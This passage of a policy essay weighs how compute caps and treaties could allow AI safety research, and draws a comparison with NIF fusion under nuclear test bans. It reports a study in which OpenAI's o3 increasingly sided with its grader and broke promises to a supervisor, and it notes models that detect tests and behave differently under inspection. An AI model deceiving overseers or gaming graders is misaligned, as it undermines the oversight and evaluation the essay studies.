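At least one company head, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now accepts part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing progress in capabilities, but not halting it, so that work on the risks can keep up. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because making superintelligence safe will probably take many years.

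If companies slow down but keep training, safety researchers will still get a more capable model to study from time to time. If training stops, they will have only existing models and will need an exemption to study a more capable one.

Most proposals also expect the limits to end eventually, usually in part through progress in safety research. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, has a years-long record of solving its problems. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts that would judge such progress, but warns that governments might not accept its verdict. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company promise not to cross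 a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. Under all of these schemes, a limit that blocked safety research would also block the progress needed to lift it.

Supporters of a moratorium have sometimes answered that safety research could continue as long as it did not involve building dangerous systems. How much this condition would hinder safety research depends on what that research needs.

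### Small experiments, existing models and new training runs

Some safety problems appear in models so small that experiments on them need very little computing. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues described a program that had learned a video game by trial and error (reinforcement learning). It was rewarded for collecting a coin, but it had learned to run to the right instead. Both habits earned the same reward during training, so researchers could not tell from the score which one it had learned.

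Other work needs access to a large model that somebody else has trained. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the video-game problem in OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. They wanted to know whether o3 had learned to do what its developers intended or only what its grader, the automated process that scores its work, would reward.

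Researchers took two copies of the same model and briefly trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If beliefs about the grader made no difference, the two copies should have behaved alike. The researchers used training to instil the beliefs because a capable model might recognise an instruction in the prompt as a test.

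They repeated this with saved versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which aimed at better capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward completion | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

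Across 14 coding tests, o3 also increasingly favored the grader over users and developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. The team also examined gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. A version trained in how to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes as the original.

The extra training in this study was presumably tiny compared with training o3 itself. But an outsider would have lacked access, since OpenAI does not publish half-trained versions of its models.

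Preventing the problem requires changing how a model learns, and that takes new training. Højmark and colleagues mention two results of this kind. Training models to cheat openly also made them misbehave in unrelated situations, and training meant to improve alignment carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Neither result shows what would have kept o3 honest through its whole run. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the run with a different method, perhaps several times, and this is where safety research starts to need frontier-scale compute.

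### Do the hardest problems appear only at the frontier?

Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when humanity could not recover from a failure. They take this as a reason to let nobody build such systems, though it could also be a reason to let safety researchers study the most capable models.

The o3 results somewhat support the idea that problems grow with training. A team with only the earlier version would have found a 16-point gap and might have considered it minor. Safety methods that work on an older model, including tests, may also fail on a newer one. When Højmark and colleagues openly stated the conflict between grader and user, the later model gpt-5.5 treated it as a test and sided with the user.

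But o3 was no longer near the frontier when the study appeared, and researchers could still find the problem in it. Existing models probably contain enough undiscovered faults to occupy researchers for years. Researchers have a stronger reason to study the newest models when they are checking that a fix still works than when they are looking for problems.

Safety work can also make models more capable. A model that stops cheating on its tests and does what the user asked is a better product. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and companies used it to turn raw language models into popular chatbots. A large run for safety research would also teach its engineers how to do large runs.

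The difficulty is greatest for plans to have AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may not be good enough to solve alignment quickly, and that building better ones means taking more of the risk the research is supposed to remove. Measurements like the one by Højmark and colleagues are much easier to defend because they add little to what o3 can do.

### What the draft agreement would permit

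Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete agreement. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. The limits are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved techniques only |
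| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To see what they mean in hardware, one can use

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second under fairly optimistic assumptions. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The agreement would require anyone with a larger cluster to keep it in a declared and monitored facility.

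The video-game experiment would be unaffected, and so would most work on existing models, because the agreement lets people keep using them. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each fragment of text. For a model with 120 billion parameters, 10²² FLOP would cover about 14 billion fragments, surely far more than a collection of invented documents contains. Højmark and colleagues could therefore probably have done their extra training without asking permission.

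The proposed limits would restrict a team that wanted to repeat o3's training with a safer method. If the team started from an existing model, it could use no more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²² FLOP, it could use only techniques on the Technical Body's list, and a new safety method would not be on the list until somebody persuaded the Technical Body to add it. The rule is meant to keep out new ways of making models more capable, but it applies to every new training method.

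Article IV of the agreement lets the Technical Body make "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe. These carveouts may include supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The article does not mention alignment research. A safety evaluation normally means testing a model, so a team that wanted to train one to study it would have to rely on the catch-all provision. Either the United States or China could then veto the exception.

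*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits but a different procedure for granting exceptions. An exception would need approval from two thirds of a 15-member council, and no single country could block it. The draft also invites governments to contribute to research on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

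Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as computing. Article VIII covers four subjects: training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training over many sites, better manufacturing of AI chips, and better chip designs. The Technical Body would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if they let officials monitor and review it. They could not do prohibited research, and governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it.

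Alignment research is not on the list, so it would be legal by default. A method that made models more honest and more capable might still fall under the first subject. The Technical Body would decide, and it could later move the boundary between controlled and prohibited work. Prohibition would end this research, but controlled status would suit much of it well, since safety researchers usually want others to examine their results.

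### One exempt laboratory

Several proposals would instead let a single international institution do AI work that is prohibited for everyone else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares three of them, by Tolga Bilge, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, and by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues.

| Proposal | Exempt institution | It alone may develop models above | Ban for everyone above |
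|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge | Joint AI Safety Laboratory | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and Wasil | Multinational AGI Consortium | 10²⁴ FLOP | – |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | International joint AI laboratory | A "tolerable" level of risk | An "unacceptable" level of risk, until adequate safeguards exist |

Alignment research would be one of the explicit tasks of Bilge's laboratory. In all three cases, scientists could study models larger than any company was allowed to train.

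People want a limit because they do not know how to build larger models safely, and an international laboratory would not know either. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". If a model escaped human control, it would not matter who had trained it. But if governments were confident that a larger model was safe, they would have little reason to stop companies from training it. An exemption could also weaken the limit politically, because a government that accepts a limit on everyone might not accept one that exempts somebody else.

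A single laboratory would still remove some of the danger. It would have no competitors to hurry it, so it could stop for a year if a test went badly. It could also spend more on security, and there would be fewer large models to steal or misuse. None of this would help if its scientists misunderstood their model. An exempt laboratory therefore seems defensible for models a little above the general limit, where the uncertainty is modest, and harder to defend the further its models exceed that limit. Bilge's upper ceiling fits this reasoning. Scher and colleagues would wait longer, and mention a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

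Scholefield and colleagues recommend supervising developers instead of exempting an institution from the threshold. Developers could exceed it if they submitted to audits by a network of government AI safety institutes, which could order a pause. The auditors would need better tests, which would have to come from safety research. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that present evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

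### How well computing power marks the boundary

Governments like the idea of limiting computing because AI chips are expensive, few companies make them, and inspectors can count them. But the amount of computing that research uses is a poor guide to its purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a study by Peter Barnett of the technical innovations behind two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP.

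That is a tenth of the amount of computing at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. Eight chips could do that much in a day and a half, and they know of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. So a limit on computing alone would miss much of the research that makes AI more capable, but would stop a safety team from repeating a large training run.

Engineers report that many ideas work well in small models but poorly in large ones, and that some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A secret project could therefore collect promising ideas on a few chips, but it would need a bigger and more visible cluster to find out which ones worked in large models. Safety researchers under a strict limit would presumably have the same problem, with no legal way to solve it.

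Anthropic has since said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

Limits set near 10²⁶ FLOP would be the least effective. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 both used that figure, and both would have missed most of these models. The ceiling in Scher and colleagues' agreement is a hundred times lower, and its harder problem is detection. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s would need about four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre of that size.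 Training a model with a tenth as much computing would take only 1,000 chips over the same four months, and they are unsure whether agencies could find that many.

The computing needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it drops to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ a little over four years from now. Finke concludes that a cap on computing would not by itself pause progress, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research for the same reason.

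Pachocki's proposed limit would rely partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees advantages in the idea but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap for safety, because o3's tendency to side with its grader grew during that stage.

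### Checking what researchers do

If the amount of computing used cannot separate permitted research from forbidden research, someone has to inspect the research itself. Scher lists 28 ways to do so, from rewards for whistleblowers to sting operations. Most are meant to catch rule-breakers, but some would also suit a laboratory permitted to do large-scale safety work. Its scientists could register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. Full-time auditors could work on site, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power stations since 1978. Officials could also test the laboratory's models for gains in ability that its declared work did not explain, which would be the most direct check on whether a safety project had turned into something else.

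Other measures on the list could hamper safety research. One would restrict chips to running only approved models. The copies of o3 that Højmark and colleagues trained on false beliefs would have needed approval before they could run, and so would a model deliberately taught to cheat.

The number of people to watch is manageable for now, as Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development. He guesses that a legal ban would cut the total effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level. But he expects AI systems to take over much of the research. These systems are easy to copy and the copies are hard to find, although governments could monitor them closely with fewer objections about privacy. AI systems could also review a suspect project's code, provided that nobody could trick them and that they did not sabotage the review.

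Some of this may begin without a treaty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their computing, how much of their research AI systems do, and how well people oversee those systems. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations the kind of access its own risk assessors have. The computing figures would show how much computing a company classes as safety work, but the evaluators would have to judge whether a run classed that way was also making the next model more capable.

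## Where does the comparison between NIF and AI safety research hold, and where does it fail?

A safety-research exemption from a ban on large AI training runs would resemble NIF's position under the nuclear test ban in two ways. Scientists could still learn some of what each ban's supporters hoped to put out of reach, and inspectors could not tell from the equipment what an experiment was for. The comparison fails on the main danger, because a NIF shot cannot become a weapon, while a training run produces a working model that could be the system governments wanted to prevent.

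### Earlier nuclear comparisons

Writers on AI policy often look to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so, many of which discuss an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes adding a counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which only countries that met the agency's standards could import advanced chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong forum post, borrows from the former nuclear deal with Iran. Finke surveys existing agreements for guidance on when to relax a limit on AI.

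A few works on AI discuss nuclear test bans. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how governments check compliance with nuclear treaties, including test bans. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for their proposed limit on AI training. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings about AI with a 1963 dispute in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

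These authors write about how to set a limit, when to lift it or how to catch people who break it. They do not seem to have asked what research a test ban should leave legal, and Hatz's review mentions neither stockpile stewardship nor laboratory fusion. The comparison with NIF below therefore does not come from this literature, except where I name an author.

Critics of nuclear analogies object that AI is too different because it has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are one narrow class of weapon. Hatz cites *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) as an example of this objection. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

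### What a safety exemption would share with NIF

NIF gives weapons scientists data that once came only from nuclear explosions, and a large safety run could similarly help AI engineers build more capable models. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes that people who fear such gains enough can argue against any ordinary alignment research during a pause. He disagrees, and regards alignment research on real AI systems as the key goal of slowing down. The unwanted benefit is probably larger for AI than for fusion. A weapons designer can use NIF's data only with old test results and a warhead design, whereas an AI company could use a better training method in its next product.

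The purpose of an experiment is as hard to infer from chips as from lasers. The CTBT avoids this problem by banning nuclear explosions for any purpose. Scher and colleagues do something similar in their draft, which treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An exemption for safety makes purpose matter again, because somebody has to decide whether a run is really for safety. An AI inspector could at least examine the training code and data, which show what behaviour a run rewards. But Scher notes that the legitimate work of some organisations looks much like the research that a ban would cover.

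The legal position of laser fusion rests largely on a statement that the United States made in 1975 and no other government opposed. No government could yet do the same for AI, because there is no international limit to interpret. One could if a treaty left its main term undefined, as the CTBT does with "nuclear explosion". The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves less room for this, because it defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including further training of a finished model. It does not define a "safety evaluation", but the vetoes it gives the United States and China would make it hard for either country to stretch the term alone. Under a looser treaty, a leading country might announce a broad interpretation and wait for objections. Its rivals would have more reason to object than other governments had in 1975, when nobody expected a powerful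 laser to fit inside a bomb.

Permission to continue research can also win over people who would otherwise oppose a ban. Stewardship helped make the test ban acceptable to the directors of the weapons laboratories, though not to the Senate. Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt a limit that has no procedure for approving further development, but he concedes that a simple halt might suit many of the limit's supporters better. AI companies would gain less from such an arrangement than the laboratories did. Stewardship let the laboratories keep their main job, looking after the warheads, whereas a strict safety exemption would let a company study a new model but not sell it. The company would therefore have a strong reason to press for looser terms.

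Those terms might loosen anyway. Stewardship spread from old warheads to new ones partly because the tools already existed. An exempt AI laboratory would have the most capable model and the staff to use it, and a government facing a cyberattack or an epidemic would want both. The carveouts in Scher and colleagues' draft already extend beyond safety. No AI exemption has existed long enough to show whether its terms would loosen. Oversight can also widen, as Baker shows. IAEA inspections covered only research reactors at first, then all of a country's declared nuclear facilities, and from the 1990s undeclared sites in many countries.

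### Where the comparison breaks down

When NIF's yield suddenly rose eightfold in August 2021, the surprise did no harm. The reaction ended in less than a billionth of a second, inside a sealed chamber, and left nothing that anyone could use as a weapon. An AI training run, however, leaves behind a working model. If the model is much more capable than its developers expected, the damage may already be done by the time they find out. Scher and colleagues want an agreement strong enough to prevent even the accidental creation of superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

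A safety run above the limit is more like a nuclear test than a NIF shot in that it tests the complete system. Research on small and existing models is closer to stewardship, because it relies on partial experiments and on judgement about how far their results apply. It also has the weakness that the Los Alamos veterans Sharp and Wood-Schultz saw in stewardship: nobody can be sure the judgement is right until someone tests the complete system.

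Weapons scientists, however, work with warheads that already exist. The United States had tested their designs, and somebody had to maintain the warheads, so the government was only choosing how to do it. A limit on AI would mainly concern systems that nobody has built. Governments could leave them unbuilt, so a large safety run needs a stronger justification than a NIF shot does. That argument is weaker if someone else is likely to build such a system anyway, in secret or after the limit collapses. Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain a halt for decades, which is one of his main reasons for wanting alignment research to continue during it.

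Models are also easy to copy. Each NIF shot destroys its target, and a country that obtained every measurement from a shot would still need an enormous laser to repeat it. But anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished product. At two bytes each, the weights of a model with 120 billion parameters take up 240 gigabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel, according to research that Hatz reviews. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models already exceeded their proposed ceiling by mid-2025. Many of these models have openly released weights, and the draft does not try to stop people from using them.

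Livermore can measure the yield of a shot to within about 5 per cent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements of this kind, which trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability itself, but they limit computing because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

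A fusion rule written in the same way would cap the laser's energy but not the yield. That would limit the yield only loosely, because just over 2 MJ of laser light at NIF produced 1.2 MJ of fusion energy in September 2022 and 8.6 MJ in April 2025. The 150-kiloton cap of 1974 was better in this respect because it limited the explosion itself. Testing a finished model is also harder than measuring a finished shot, since some models detect tests and behave differently in them.

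Many writers also contrast visible nuclear facilities with AI development, which is easy to hide. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that nuclear arms control is a good guide for writing AI rules but not for enforcing them, because nobody can inspect an AI model the way they inspect a reactor. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, a LessWrong post, argues that a country can hardly conduct a nuclear test today without someone detecting it. This is true of large tests, but very small ones can go undetected.

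The contrast is weakest for the largest training runs. Belfield notes that they need huge, expensive data centres and that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Smaller runs are much harder to find. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI.

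The size of training run that matters is also shrinking as training methods improve. Carlsmith calculates that, at recent rates of improvement, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, though he notes that progress would probably slow during a pause. Fusion has had no comparable drop in the scale required. The lowest laser energy at which NIF has achieved a target gain above one has fallen only from 2.05 to 1.9 MJ.

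### A request to train a model above the limit

Suppose a laboratory asks to train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft, in order to study deception. It would do the run twice, once with the usual training method and once with a new method meant to keep the model honest. It would save copies throughout and give each copy tests like those that researchers gave to OpenAI's o3. On 1,000 H100 chips, each run would take

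3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 3 million seconds, or about five weeks.

Governments and researchers have tried to keep civilian fusion apart from weapons work through secrecy, target design, separate institutions and outside observation. Rules based on these methods would each treat the request differently.

Secrecy would allow both runs but restrict what the laboratory could release. It could publish its findings about deception but would have to protect the weights and any method that made the model more capable. Scher and colleagues point to an American precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made data about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced them, even outside the government. A dishonest laboratory could exploit such a rule by training a commercial model, calling it deception research and refusing to show anyone the results. Secrecy would also hinder honest researchers,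 because other scientists would need the details of the new method to check that it worked. The secrets might also leak. Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, a case Hatz cites from Toby Ord's work. Above all, secrecy would not protect against a model that is dangerous even inside the laboratory.

The design rule would follow the French policy on fusion energy, which allows direct drive but not indirect drive or weapons codes. The laboratory could train a large model if it left out the most dangerous abilities, for instance by removing virology and AI engineering from the training data. Carlsmith discusses a broader proposal by Aguirre to give up AI systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and suspects that it would sacrifice more of AI's benefits than Aguirre hopes. Leaving out abilities could also ruin a study of deception, since a model that plans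 badly may not deceive in the ways that matter.

Such a rule is also easy to undo. Operators can re-aim a direct-drive laser at a hohlraum, and engineers could later teach the model the subjects they had left out. The draft agreement allows further training without approval, up to a three-hundredth of the original run, and that might well be enough to teach them.

If the rule depended on the institution, only a body with no products to sell could do the run. This would remove the main motive for passing off commercial training as safety research. But staff could take what they learned to a company, as fusion researchers have done, and whoever controlled the institution would control its models. Carlsmith's most prominent worry about the side effects of restraint is that it could concentrate power. Within a country, he would keep approval separate from development, as aviation regulators certify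 aircraft without building any.

Between rival countries, even the approving body could expose a laboratory's methods, because it would have to examine them. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it showed to an international staff would reach China. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, this would be almost certain, because the technical body must pass the information it receives to both governments. Either government could approve a foreign request in order to learn the methods, then use them in its own secret project.

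Observation would let the run continue as long as inspectors were satisfied. For runs the draft already permits, the technical body could ask for saved copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour looked worrying. Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that no forbidden research was under way. Inspectors would learn far more from these measures than satellites can show about China's laser in Mianyang. Observation is also the only one of the four approaches that could stop a run that was going wrong.

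Observation would be less reliable in this experiment. If the laboratory is right to suspect that its model may deceive people, the model may behave well whenever inspectors test it. Inspectors would need evidence beyond the model's influence, such as the training data and records of what the chips had done. The draft would let them check those records by rerunning declared work.

A laboratory could also follow its plan in front of inspectors and apply what it had learned on undeclared chips elsewhere. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but an earlier system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon as a result.

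The most workable permission would probably require the run to take place at an institution with nothing to sell, under inspectors who could stop it. The institution would guard the model's weights closely and delete them at the end. Deletion would destroy the model as the explosion destroys a NIF target, but inspectors could never be certain that nobody had kept a copy.

These terms seem adequate for this request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, more than either of the laboratory's runs, and anyone can download it. Inspectors would still have to check which training methods the laboratory used, because newer ones could make its model more capable than gpt-oss-120b. If the laboratory asked for a run larger than any before it, inspectors would have no existing model to compare it with, and they could test every saved copy without knowing what the next one would be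 able to do.
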